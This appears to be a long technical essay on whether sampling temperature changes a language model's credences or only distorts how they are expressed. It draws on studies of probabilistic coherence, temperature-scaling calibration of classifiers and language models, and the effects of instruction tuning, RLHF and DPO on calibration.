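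So if credences must be coherent, and the yes-or-no probabilities are the model's credences, changing the temperature can't move the model from one rational belief state to another. A model that is coherent at T = 1 becomes more opinionated at T = 0.5, but also incoherent.

This doesn't tell us which temperature is the right one. Another network might give 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at T = 0.5, which add up to 1. At T = 1 that network would give 0.5, 0.396 and 0.333, which add up to 1.229.

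### Must a believer be coherent?

People's credences often break the laws of probability. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes support theory, a psychological account of such errors. The theory predicts that people's probabilities for a hypothesis and its negation add up to about 1, while their probabilities for three or more exhaustive hypotheses add up to more than 1. The race has the same pattern at T = 2. Nobody concludes from this pattern that people lack credences, so it can't show by itself that the numbers at T = 2 aren't the model's credences.

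Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she falls short of a standard that applies to her, while a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it. They argue that the requirement of logical consistency doesn't apply to base models, since these models learn from text that contradicts itself, whereas people learn from a world that doesn't. A defender of the belief-change view could accept all of this and still hold that lowering the temperature makes a model irrational if it was trained for truthfulness, because the requirement can apply to such a model.

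That position is consistent, but it explains the outputs less simply than the expression view does. Every row of the table follows from one coherent set of credences and one number, T. An interpreter can therefore attribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the model at every setting and treat temperature as a distortion in its answers, rather than attribute a new incoherent set of credences at each setting. This seems a good reason to prefer the expression view for a model that is coherent at some temperature.

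Psychologists have explained human errors in a similar way. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, describe the Bayesian Sampler, a model in which a person has a coherent underlying probability θ, draws N mental samples from it and combines them with a prior of strength β. On average she reports

`(N * θ + β) / (N + 2β)`

which is closer to 0.5 than θ is. With N = 10 and β = 1, the race's probabilities become 0.5, 0.333 and 0.25, which add up to 1.08. Here too the underlying probabilities are coherent and the reports aren't. This is a theory about people, though, and Zhu and Griffiths offer its extension to language models only as a conjecture.

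Rational belief change also has to respect the logical relations between propositions, and changing the temperature takes no account of them. Model editing, in which researchers change particular facts in a trained network, has a related difficulty. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) criticises the usual treatment of such edits as belief revision and lists twelve open problems, some of which concern the assumption that language models have editable beliefs.

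### How coherent real models are

The race argument assumes the model is coherent at T = 1. If real models aren't coherent there either, changing the temperature doesn't make a coherent model incoherent.

Li and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the three-way race on Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, and Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. They used 160 items, each with three mutually exclusive labels. In 100 of them, the labels were that a hypothesis followed from a premise, contradicted it or did neither. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They then asked one question that listed all three labels.

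Qwen's "Yes" probabilities for the three labels added up to 0.71 on average, and Jev's to 1.14. Qwen's total happens to match the race at T = 0.5, but a low temperature can't explain it, because Li and colleagues read the log-probabilities before any sampling adjustment. Qwen also failed on negations, which temperature alone could not cause. The sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, against 0.064 for Jev. When they asked Qwen to write its probabilities as numbers, the difference was 0.122, so the result depended heavily on how they obtained the probabilities.

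No temperature would make all of Qwen's answers coherent. In 196 of 480 pairs, "No" was the likelier answer both to the statement and to its negation. If each answer is a single token, changing the temperature can't make "Yes" the likelier answer to either, so both "Yes" probabilities stay below 0.5 and their sum stays below 1. With three labels, some higher temperature would bring any sum below 1 to exactly 1, because the sum approaches 1.5 as T rises. The temperature needed would differ from item to item, and there's no reason to expect it to be 1, so coherence doesn't favour the training temperature for this way of reading Qwen.

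The yes-or-no and list formats also disagreed on the same label, by an average of 0.091 for Jev and 0.131 for Qwen. In the race, that kind of disagreement appeared only when T was not 1.

Incoherence also appears when models state their probabilities in words or figures. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's return the next day would fall in one of four ranges or in some combination of them. For each of 100 cases, they asked 14 questions, each in a separate session. The profit an opponent could guarantee ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The race's 0.095 at T = 0.5 lies within that range, although profits from different sets of events are only roughly comparable. Asking GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once nearly eliminated its incoherence. At T = 1, 95% of that model's answers were identical in all five repetitions,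 so random sampling wasn't the main cause of the incoherence, and a lower temperature could have changed little.

The best recent models come close to coherence on a harder test. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models records from which they had to infer something hidden, such as whether a newspaper that reports on a factory closure is careful or careless. In separate calls, Potash asked for the probability of the closure, the probability that the newspaper was careful, and the probability of the closure given a careful newspaper and given a careless one. In one item the correct values satisfy 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, and a coherent model's answers should fit together in the same way even if they are wrong.

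GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from those implied by its other answers by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5 was much less coherent, with a gap of 0.37 in log-odds, or about 9 points for probabilities near 50%. Yet every model's probabilities for the hidden possibilities added up to about 1, with a median error of at most 0.02. So checking sums can miss other kinds of incoherence, just as checking negations misses the fault in the race.

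Older models did worse on simpler tests. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) used GPT-4o to help write negated, narrower and broader versions of 517 uncertain claims, then tested seven models at T = 0.7. When they asked directly for a probability, the probabilities of a claim and its negation added up to more than 1.10 or less than 0.90 in 53% of cases for GPT-4o mini and 94% for Llama 3. On average, the models gave the narrower claim the lower probability only 58% of the time.

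Zhu and Griffiths used two temperatures, 0 and 1, with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. They asked for probabilities of 24 pairs of events, such as a rainy day and a cold day, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One of these was P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). People's answers tend to give sums near zero when as many terms are added as subtracted, as in this one, but not otherwise, and the models' errors followed the same pattern. Lower temperatures tended to make repeated answers to the same question more alike. Repeatable answers can still be incoherent, since a model that always answered 0.5 would give a three-way race a total of 1.5. In their discussion, Zhu and Griffiths don't compare the sums at the two temperatures, and temperature in their experiment acted on the tokens of a written number, not on "Yes" and "No".

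None of these studies applied several temperatures to yes-or-no probabilities and checked whether those for exclusive options still added up to 1. The check doesn't require new model runs. Li and colleagues published their raw logs, and anyone with the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" can calculate the sums for Qwen at any temperature.

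## A classifier whose confidence was corrected with one number

Image classifiers complicate the log-loss argument, which favours the temperature used in training. Engineers train them with log loss at T = 1, but their confidence at that temperature is often badly calibrated, and a different temperature removes most of the calibration error.

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. It computes a logit for each label, and its confidence is the probability it gives the most likely one. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but much too confident. A 110-layer ResNet that sorted small photographs into 100 categories mislabelled 27.83% of the test images and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.53%. An older five-layer network mislabelled 44.92% of the same images, but its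 ECE was only 4.85%.

Guo and colleagues left the ResNet's weights unchanged and fitted a single temperature on images they had kept out of training. The ResNet's ECE on the test images fell from 16.53% to 1.26%, while its error rate stayed at 27.83% because temperature never changes which label comes first. For DenseNet, a 161-layer network tested on the larger ImageNet dataset, ECE fell from 6.28% to 1.99% and the error rate stayed at 22.57%. The method did not help a classifier of Reuters news articles that was already well calibrated. Its ECE rose slightly, from 0.85% to 0.91%.

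Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the log loss by becoming more confident. Guo and colleagues think this is why large networks are overconfident. Late in one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while their log loss got worse. So the argument that training makes T = 1 the best single temperature applies only to the training data, and another temperature can be better on new data.

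According to Mattei and Loureiro, the statistician David Cox had used the same adjustment in 1958 to test whether probabilities for yes-or-no events were calibrated. He estimated the multiplier that corresponds to 1/T and checked whether it differed from 1. A multiplier below 1 (a temperature above 1) showed that the probabilities "vary too much". Medical researchers still use versions of the test.

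### Fitting the temperature

The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect examples with known labels that the network didn't see in training.
2. Run the network once on each example and save the logits.
3. Choose a trial temperature and calculate the average log loss on the correct labels at that temperature.
4. Try other temperatures until the log loss is as low as possible.

The best temperature is easy to find. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so a search can't get stuck at a temperature that is only locally best. Guo and colleagues found theirs in about ten iterations, within a fraction of a second. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a test of language models on altered French inputs, tries 201 temperatures between 0.05 and 200 and then refines the best one.

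The log loss on a single example is also called surprise, since it is large when the network gave the truth a low probability. The network's probabilities also predict how large the surprise should be on average. For a coin that a forecaster thinks is fair, for example, the predicted surprise is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Writing β for 1/T, Mattei and Loureiro show that the slope of the log loss is

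`dL/dβ = (actual average surprise - predicted average surprise) / β`

At the fitted temperature, the slope of the loss is zero, so the average actual surprise equals the average predicted surprise. If the actual surprise is larger, the network is overconfident by this measure, and a higher temperature reduces the loss.

Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and an engineer has five labelled photographs to fit the temperature. The chosen label's logit exceeds the other by 4, 3, 2.5, 2 and 1, and only the third choice is wrong. At T = 1, the confidences are 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.73. They average 0.89, but the network is right on only four of the five photographs. The surprise is 0.02 for the first photograph and 2.58 for the third.

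| Temperature | Actual average surprise | Predicted average surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The loss is lowest at T = 2, where the two columns agree. The confidences there are 0.88, 0.82, 0.78, 0.73 and 0.62, which average 0.77. This is a little below the accuracy of 0.80 because matching surprise isn't the same as matching accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro also describe a method that sets the average confidence equal to the accuracy, which would give a temperature of about 1.68 here.

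Suppose the third choice had been right as well. The average surprise would be 0.12 at T = 1 and 0.03 at T = 0.5, and would approach zero as T did. Mattei and Loureiro prove that this always happens when the calibration set contains no errors. Complete confidence is correct if the network really never makes mistakes, but more often the set is too small to include any, and the fit makes an overconfident network worse. They suggest keeping T at 1 or above, or smoothing the fit slightly. Similarly, once a network labels every training image correctly, larger logits still lower its training loss, so further training keeps enlarging them.

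### Whose probability is it?

The fitted temperature lowered the network's confidence in the first photograph from 0.98 at T = 1 to 0.88. The network's credence may have been 0.88 all along, and the engineer has now found the right scale for reading it. Or 0.88 may be the engineer's credence, reached in the way people discount an overconfident forecaster. If a colleague is right 80% of the time when she says she is 95% sure, a sensible listener's credence is 0.80, while hers is still 0.95.

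The best evidence that the fit recovers the network's own credence is that one number is enough to correct its confidence. Guo and colleagues also tried a method with a separate multiplier for each label, and it learned nearly the same multiplier for all of them. This is what we would expect if the network's information were sound and only the scale were wrong. Logits have no scale of their own, so an engineer has to supply one. Using outside facts to do so needn't make the resulting credence the engineer's instead of the network's. A thermometer maker also uses outside facts when marking the scale with ice and boiling water, but the thermometer still measures the temperature of the water it is put in.

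Labels show how often the network is right, not how confident it is, so they can't reveal the scale of its credences the way ice reveals a thermometer's zero point. If the network's credence really is 0.98 and it is overconfident, the fit will still return 0.88. The procedure can't distinguish an overconfident belief that the output reports accurately from a well-calibrated belief that the output exaggerates. It gives the network's credence only if that credence was calibrated to begin with, which is what the engineer wanted to find out.

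The corrected confidence for a photograph also depends on which other photographs the engineer collected. If her set had left out the third photograph, T would have gone to 0 and the corrected confidence for the first would have been 1, although the network's computation on the first would have been the same. It would be strange for the network's belief about one photograph to depend on the others in this way. It is normal for the engineer's credence to do so, since she would have had different evidence about how reliable the network is.

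The fitted temperature also varies between tasks and methods. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that one value, 2.5, worked for several tests, which supports the idea of a fixed scale inside the model. But *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports a fitted value of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on two-option questions about latitude. *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (Giovannotti and Gammerman, 2024) tested Llama 2 7B on yes-or-no questions. The calibration error was lowest near T = 1.8 when the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were taken from the whole vocabulary, and near T = 33 when they were normalised over those two words only. Because the model and the questions were the same, neither value can simply be the scale of the model's beliefs.

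A third possibility, which suits someone who thinks temperature changes belief, is that the network and its fitted temperature together form a slightly retrained system whose own credence is 0.88. Fitting T uses labels to reduce log loss, as the network's original training did. Guo and colleagues implement the temperature as an extra multiplication between the logits and the softmax, which would have the same effect as rescaling the weights that produce the logits. On this view, it doesn't matter that the original network never saw the labels used to fit T, because the new system has learned from them. Arbitrarily changing the temperature from 1 to 0.5 is different because it involves no learning. But fitting T teaches the new system only how reliable the old one was, and nothing about cats.

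When an engineer corrects a classifier's confidence, the corrected number seems better read as the engineer's credence than as the network's. This reading explains why the number changes with the calibration set, without assuming that the network's own beliefs were calibrated. It also leaves open whether the output at T = 1 shows what the network believes, since an accurate measure of an overconfident belief would be badly calibrated.

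Evidence about the network's own credence would have to come from something other than an answer key, such as its behaviour. An image classifier does little except output labels, but a language model can also decline to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked four language models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They corrected each model's confidence with a temperature fitted on a separate 1,000 questions. They then asked the original questions again with a fifth option, to abstain, and the corrected confidence from the first round predicted which questions the models declined. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they also changed the internal activity directly. Adding a pattern associated with high confidence made the model abstain less often, and subtracting the pattern made it abstain more often.

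Something in these models works like confidence, but the corrected probability captures only part of it. Kumaran and colleagues separately collected the models' stated confidence, which also helped to predict abstention, even though it was worse than the corrected probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Decoding the models' internal activity showed that it contains information both measures miss.

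Abstention also doesn't easily show which confidence scale is right, because the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain changes with the temperature used to calculate it. Kumaran and colleagues' last experiment comes closer. It told each model to abstain when its confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied. If a model given a 70% threshold began to abstain when its corrected confidence, rather than its uncorrected confidence, fell below 0.70, that would support the corrected scale without an answer key. But the instructions asked the model to rate its confidence first, so the test might show only that it follows its own ratings.

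### What one number can't correct

A fitted temperature can raise or lower a network's overall confidence, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the network's confidence doesn't already differ between them. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested this with Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model that also accepts images. For each of 100 food photographs, the model chose among four names for the dish and wrote down how confident it was. Ferdous then repeated the test with six kinds of damage to the photographs, such as blur and darkness, at three levels of severity.

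Ferdous applied the temperature to the model's stated confidence, not to its token probabilities. The model was underconfident on clean images, where it was right 99% of the time but its stated confidence was usually about 90%. Ferdous fitted T = 0.50 on separate clean images, and the ECE on the clean test images fell from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe darkness, the model's accuracy fell to 22%, barely different from guessing, but its stated confidence still averaged 87%. The same temperature raised the ECE there from 0.650 to 0.756.

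Both results follow from a short calculation if the temperature acts on the odds that the answer is right. A confidence of 0.90 is odds of 9 to 1. Setting T = 0.5 squares the odds to 81 to 1, which is a confidence of 0.988, close to the accuracy of 0.99. It also raises a confidence of 0.87 to 0.978, which is further from the accuracy of 0.22 in the dark. Raising the temperature wouldn't have solved the problem in the dark either, because even an infinite temperature would only have lowered 0.87 to 0.50.

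Part of the failure comes from fitting the temperature on one kind of image and using it on another. The ECE rose in five of the 19 conditions, and the model was right no more than 93% of the time in any of them. The stated confidence also hardly varied. It averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, and applying a temperature to a constant gives another constant. A constant confidence can match the average accuracy on one set of images, but it doesn't show which answers to distrust.

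Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On clean images, the model's stated confidence scored 0.49 and its average token probability scored 0.92, but the model got only one of the 100 images wrong, so both scores depend on that one answer. In severe darkness, the token probability scored only 0.62, with a margin of error that included 0.5, so correcting the token probabilities wouldn't have helped much there.

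Changing the temperature can't reorder answers by confidence when there are two options, but it can when there are four. Kumaran and colleagues' claim that temperature preserves this order, and so can't change this score, therefore doesn't always hold. Suppose the options have probabilities 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01 for one question, and 0.48, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.17 for another. At T = 1, the model is slightly more confident in its top answer to the first question. At T = 0.5, its confidence in the top answers is 0.52 and 0.72, so the order has reversed.

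### Temperatures that depend on the input

If a temperature that suits clean photographs is wrong for dark ones, an obvious fix is to choose a temperature for each input. Researchers have tried this for language models, with mixed results.

Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, choose a temperature for each new task without any labelled examples from it. They train a small extra network on several labelled tasks to predict a temperature from the language model's internal representation of a question, then average its predictions over all the questions in the new task. They found that a single temperature for each set of questions calibrated better than a separate one for each question.

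*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) predicts a separate temperature for each token. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) compares that method with a single fitted temperature on three language models of seven or eight billion parameters. Lamb and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and calculated confidence from the groups. With Qwen-2.5-7B on questions about a supplied passage, the spread of answers across the groups separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.569 at T = 1, 0.579 with a temperature for each token, and 0.780 with a single fitted temperature. The per-token method did slightly better in a few other comparisons, but the single temperature was better overall.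 Lamb and colleagues think the per-token method adjusts to filler words. Their temperatures also changed which answers the model sampled, so the experiment did more than correct the confidence of fixed outputs.

*Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) suggests that predicting the right temperature is the hard part. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them, so the aim is to make the small model's probabilities match the larger model's. Choosing the best temperature for each token with hindsight gained more than replacing T = 1 with one fitted temperature per task. Choosing only between 0 and 1 for each token still gave 70 to 76% of the full gain. But small networks trained to predict the temperature from the models' internal activity did no better than a single temperature, and sometimes slightly worse.

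The gain from choosing the temperature in hindsight may overstate what a better predictor could achieve. Someone who already knows the right token can set T near 0 when the model's top-ranked token is correct and higher when it isn't, so the choice of temperature adds information the model may not have had. If a predictor succeeded using only the model's internal activity, that would suggest the activity carries information about reliability that the output probabilities leave out. An engineer could use that information to improve her own credence, but it would also be some evidence about the model's credence.

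Even the best temperature for each input can't change the order in which a model ranks its options. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) measures how far a model's samples are from a target distribution. Even with the best temperature for each prompt, chosen after seeing the results, ten of twelve models produced samples further from the target than they did after further training.

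### A correction that doesn't depend on temperature

Giovannotti and Gammerman avoid choosing a temperature. They use a Venn–Abers predictor, a method that replaces a network's scores with calibrated probabilities using labelled examples. For yes-or-no questions, it works as follows. The labelled examples are ranked by the network's score for "Yes", and the method fits the step function that best predicts how often the true answer is yes, with the rule that the function can never go down as the score rises. To handle a new question, it adds the question to the examples and fits the function twice, once as if the answer were no and once as if it were yes. This gives two probabilities of yes, p0 and p1, which it combines as

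`p = p1 / (1 - p0 + p1)`

If p0 is 0.70 and p1 is 0.76, for example, p is 0.72. A wide gap between p0 and p1 indicates that the estimate is uncertain, which a single fitted temperature can't show.

The step function uses only the order of the scores, not their sizes. When each score is the probability of "Yes" out of "Yes" and "No" alone, changing the temperature doesn't change the order, so the final probability should be the same at every temperature. That probability is a clear case of an engineer's credence, because the network only ranks the questions, and the engineer learns from the labels how often the answer is yes at each rank.

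Giovannotti and Gammerman fitted the Venn–Abers method on about 2,500 labelled questions and tested it with Llama 2 7B on another 10,156. The Venn–Abers probabilities had a low calibration error at nearly every temperature, whichever tokens they used for yes and no, while the model's own probabilities were well calibrated only at particular temperatures. Below T = 1 the Venn–Abers error also rose. Giovannotti and Gammerman suggest that low temperatures push the scores so close to 0 and 1 that there is little room to adjust them. But the method uses only the order of the scores, so rounding is a more likely cause. A logit gap of 4 at T = 0.1 gives a probability so close to 1 that a computer may store it as exactly 1, and the method can't rank scores that round to the same number.

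## A chat-trained model recalibrated with a temperature of 2.5

An engineer can check an image classifier's corrected temperature only against the right answers. With a chat model, she can also compare the corrected probabilities with those of the base model, which developers trained further to respond helpfully. If that training only sharpened the base model's probabilities, a higher temperature would restore them, and it would be natural to say that the model had kept its beliefs and learned to express them more strongly.

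### A side experiment at Anthropic

The evidence goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 study by researchers at Anthropic that was mainly about base models. They tested four, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on several sets of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. Each question listed its options under letters, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each letter. To draw a calibration curve, they sorted these probabilities into groups of equal size and plotted each group's average probability against the share of its predictions that were correct. The largest base models were well calibrated in this format, even on a set built around common human misconceptions.

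In what they called a quick experiment, the researchers then tested a chat model that Anthropic had trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare responses, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training pushes the language model towards responses that this network scores highly. At T = 1 the chat model's calibration curves looked very poor. Dividing its logits by the same value, 2.5, largely fixed them on all three evaluations.

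The poor calibration didn't surprise the researchers, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. They warned that more intensive training of this kind "might distort calibration in ways that cannot be remedied in this way". The result made them hopeful that good calibration can survive some forms of further training, but they didn't discuss whether the chat model's beliefs had survived.

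### What the temperature would have to undo

The inference from calibration to belief is easiest to assess in a case where it works. Suppose a base model assigns four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and chat training only multiplies every logit by 2.5.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, T = 1 | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Chat model, T = 1 | 0.889 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
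| Chat model, T = 2.5 | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 |

At T = 1 this chat model gives exactly the probabilities that the base model gives at T = 0.4, so anyone who holds the expression view has to decide whether the two believe the same thing. Keeling and Street's argument about who sets the temperature suggests that they don't. The base model's 0.889 comes from a setting outside the network, while the chat model's 0.889 comes from its own weights and so can plausibly be called its credence. Someone who thinks the chat model still believes 0.60 has to accept that weights can exaggerate a belief just as a temperature setting can. But then temperature can't be a matter of expression just because it is applied after the last layer. The problem doesn't arise on the belief-change view, where both systems have a credence of 0.889 and raising the temperature to 2.5 gives the chat model a new one.

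The claim that training only sharpened a real chat model's probabilities can be tested. If it is true, a single temperature must undo the sharpening on every task. If history required 2.5 and chemistry 1.2, training would have changed the model in a way that depends on the subject. The options must also keep the base model's ranking, because changing the temperature cannot reorder them.

The temperature must also restore the base model's probabilities, which is a stronger requirement than calibration. Suppose a test has equal numbers of history and chemistry questions, each with two options. The base model gets 90% of the history questions right with a confidence of 0.90, and 60% of the chemistry questions right with a confidence of 0.60. After chat training, it picks the same answers but has a confidence of 0.94 in every answer. At T = 2.5 that confidence falls to 0.75, which is the share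 of questions it gets right, so the expected calibration error is zero. But the chat-trained model is equally confident in both subjects at every temperature, so no temperature can restore the base model's 0.90 for history and 0.60 for chemistry.

Anthropic's researchers reported the chat model's calibration but didn't compare its probabilities with the base model's on each question. The closest evidence they cited was an earlier Anthropic test of gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. If training had only sharpened the probabilities, the gap between the logits of any two options would be 2.5 times as large in the chat model as in the base model. Anyone with both models' logits can check this without an answer key.

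### Favourites that changed

Results in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) allow a rough check on whether options keep their order. The team gave three base models instruction tuning, the stage of chat training in which a model learns from example responses, and tested the base and tuned versions on two translated sets of exam questions, MMLU-ProX in 29 languages and GlobalMMLU in 42. The table gives the expected calibration error for each base model and for versions tuned on two collections of responses, OpenHermes and Tulu3Mixture.

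| Model | Questions | Base | Tuned on OpenHermes | Tuned on Tulu3Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MMLU-ProX | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | GlobalMMLU | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU-ProX | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.129 |
| Mistral 7B | GlobalMMLU | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-ProX | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.163 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GlobalMMLU | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 |

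Calibration got worse in ten of the twelve comparisons. The exceptions are both Mistral 7B on MMLU-ProX, where the error fell slightly after tuning.

Accuracy rose in every case, so tuning must have changed how these models rank the answer options. Gemma answered 13.7% of the MMLU-ProX questions correctly before tuning and 25.3% after tuning on OpenHermes, so its top-ranked option must have changed on at least 11.6% of the questions. The same subtraction gives at least 3.7% for every tuned model on MMLU-ProX and between 0.8% and 4.6% on GlobalMMLU. These are lower limits, because switching from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect accuracy, and switches from right to wrong cancel out switches from wrong to right.

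A temperature applied to the option probabilities can't produce those changes, but they aren't necessarily changes of belief. MMLU-ProX questions have up to ten options, so the untuned Gemma was doing little better than guessing, and part of what it learned may have been how to handle a list of options. If so, tuning improved how the model expresses what it knows, but in a very different way from a change of temperature.

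The probabilities didn't always become sharper either. On MMLU-ProX, the average entropy of Llama's option probabilities rose from 0.391 to 0.435 after tuning on OpenHermes and to 0.583 after tuning on Tulu3Mixture. Raising the temperature of these tuned models would move their entropy further from the base model's. These results show that chat training can do more than sharpen probabilities, but they don't show that Anthropic's RLHF model changed in the same way, because Huang and colleagues tested instruction tuning without any preference training.

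### Confidence in a meaning

The Anthropic method measures a model's confidence by the probability it gives to one letter, which works because the letter is the whole answer. Asked an open question such as "What is the capital of France?", a model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and the probability of any one of these strings is not its confidence that the capital is Paris. Anthropic's researchers stressed that their base models needed to see the options first, since otherwise the many ways of phrasing an answer would spoil the calibration.

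Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured confidence in meanings instead. They sampled 50 answers to each question at T = 1 and grouped the answers that meant the same thing, using a second language model to group the non-mathematical ones. The model's confidence was the share of answers in the largest group, and it was counted as correct if that group matched the reference answer. A model that is calibrated over meanings would, for example, be right on about 70% of the questions where its largest group holds 70% of the samples.

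More than 650 such evaluations covered models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, using trivia, hard factual questions, school mathematics and competition mathematics. Nearly all the base models, including models with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many of the chat-trained versions were poorly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

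One comparison used the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised tuning on example responses, and a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model to raise the probability of responses people preferred relative to the ones they rejected. When the models answered in full sentences, the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

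Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of loss. Pretraining and supervised tuning use log loss, which is a proper scoring rule. DPO and reinforcement learning use objectives that aren't proper scoring rules, so there is no reason to expect calibration from them, although it is possible.

That explanation has a gap to fill, because log loss scores tokens, and the model never sees a score for its confidence in a meaning. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on answers that mean Paris, and on questions like this one its leading meaning is right 60% of the time. Lowering the total for the leading meaning to 0.60, without changing the relative probabilities of the phrasings inside it, would cut the average log loss by

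`0.4 * ln(0.4 / 0.3) - 0.6 * ln(0.7 / 0.6) = 0.023`

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment of this sort lowers its loss. They then assume that very long training has already given a base model any such improvement that was easy to learn.

Whether this adjustment is easy depends on what the network can work out before it starts writing. To reduce the probability of every Paris answer by the right amount, it must adjust the probabilities of its first token, which requires estimating how likely it is to end up saying Paris. It can plausibly do this for a question about a capital city. This is much less plausible for a hard mathematics problem that the model works through in steps, because the answer takes shape only along the way. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only the link between calibration and the loss, and have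 weaker versions of the other steps.

Their experiments fit the account. They trained a small add-on for Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes to predict, from the question alone, the spread of the model's own final answers. Where this was easy to learn, the model tended to be calibrated. Base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were badly calibrated because they were underconfident. On school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right, but it appeared in well under 100% of the samples.

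This account gives some support to the expression view. If a base model can be calibrated over meanings, its weights contain something like an estimate of how likely each answer is, regardless of phrasing. But the add-on learned to predict the model's own answers at T = 1, right or wrong, and an estimate of what the model will say about France is not yet a degree of belief about France.

### Which stage does the damage

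An earlier study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), reached the opposite conclusion about which stage of training harms calibration. It measured calibration as the base model LLaMA-7B went through instruction tuning and then RLHF, using predictions of the next token in ordinary text, the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, and the letter of the answer to MMLU questions. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and more passes through the tuning data usually made it worse still. Three subsequent passes of RLHF did no significant further harm.

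The studies differ in at least three ways that could explain this. Zhu and colleagues measured single tokens, while Nakkiran and colleagues measured meanings, and the studies used different preference-training methods. Zhu and colleagues also ran RLHF with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They had found that LoRA limits the damage from instruction tuning, so it may have limited the damage from RLHF as well. Their result shows that preference training doesn't have to add to the harm, but it doesn't show that an earlier stage caused the miscalibration in Anthropic's RLHF model or the Mistral version with DPO.

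The need to recalibrate a chat-trained model is hard to explain by the type of loss alone. Instruction tuning uses log loss, which by that explanation should leave a model calibrated. But the loss now rewards matching the frequencies in a fairly small collection of responses. Zhu and colleagues found that Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses that a GPT model generated from 175 seed tasks, harmed calibration more than conversations written by volunteers did. They suspect that the generated data are too uniform.

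Training a model several times on the same small set of responses can also make it increasingly certain of their exact words. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of base models watch the loss on text the model hasn't seen and stop before it rises, whereas people who train image classifiers often keep training. Repeated training on a small set of responses is closer to the classifier case.

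In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) tried to reduce this certainty during tuning. In ordinary tuning, the loss is smallest when the token in the example response has a probability of 1. Label smoothing gives that token a target of about 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the vocabulary. They tuned three base models on three datasets, with and without smoothing, and tested them on MMLU. Smoothing reduced the calibration error in all nine cases. For example, the error fell from 0.134 to 0.094 for Mistral 7B tuned on Alpaca, and from 0.353 to 0.016 for Gemma 2 2B tuned on OpenHermes. Accuracy never changed by more than 0.011.

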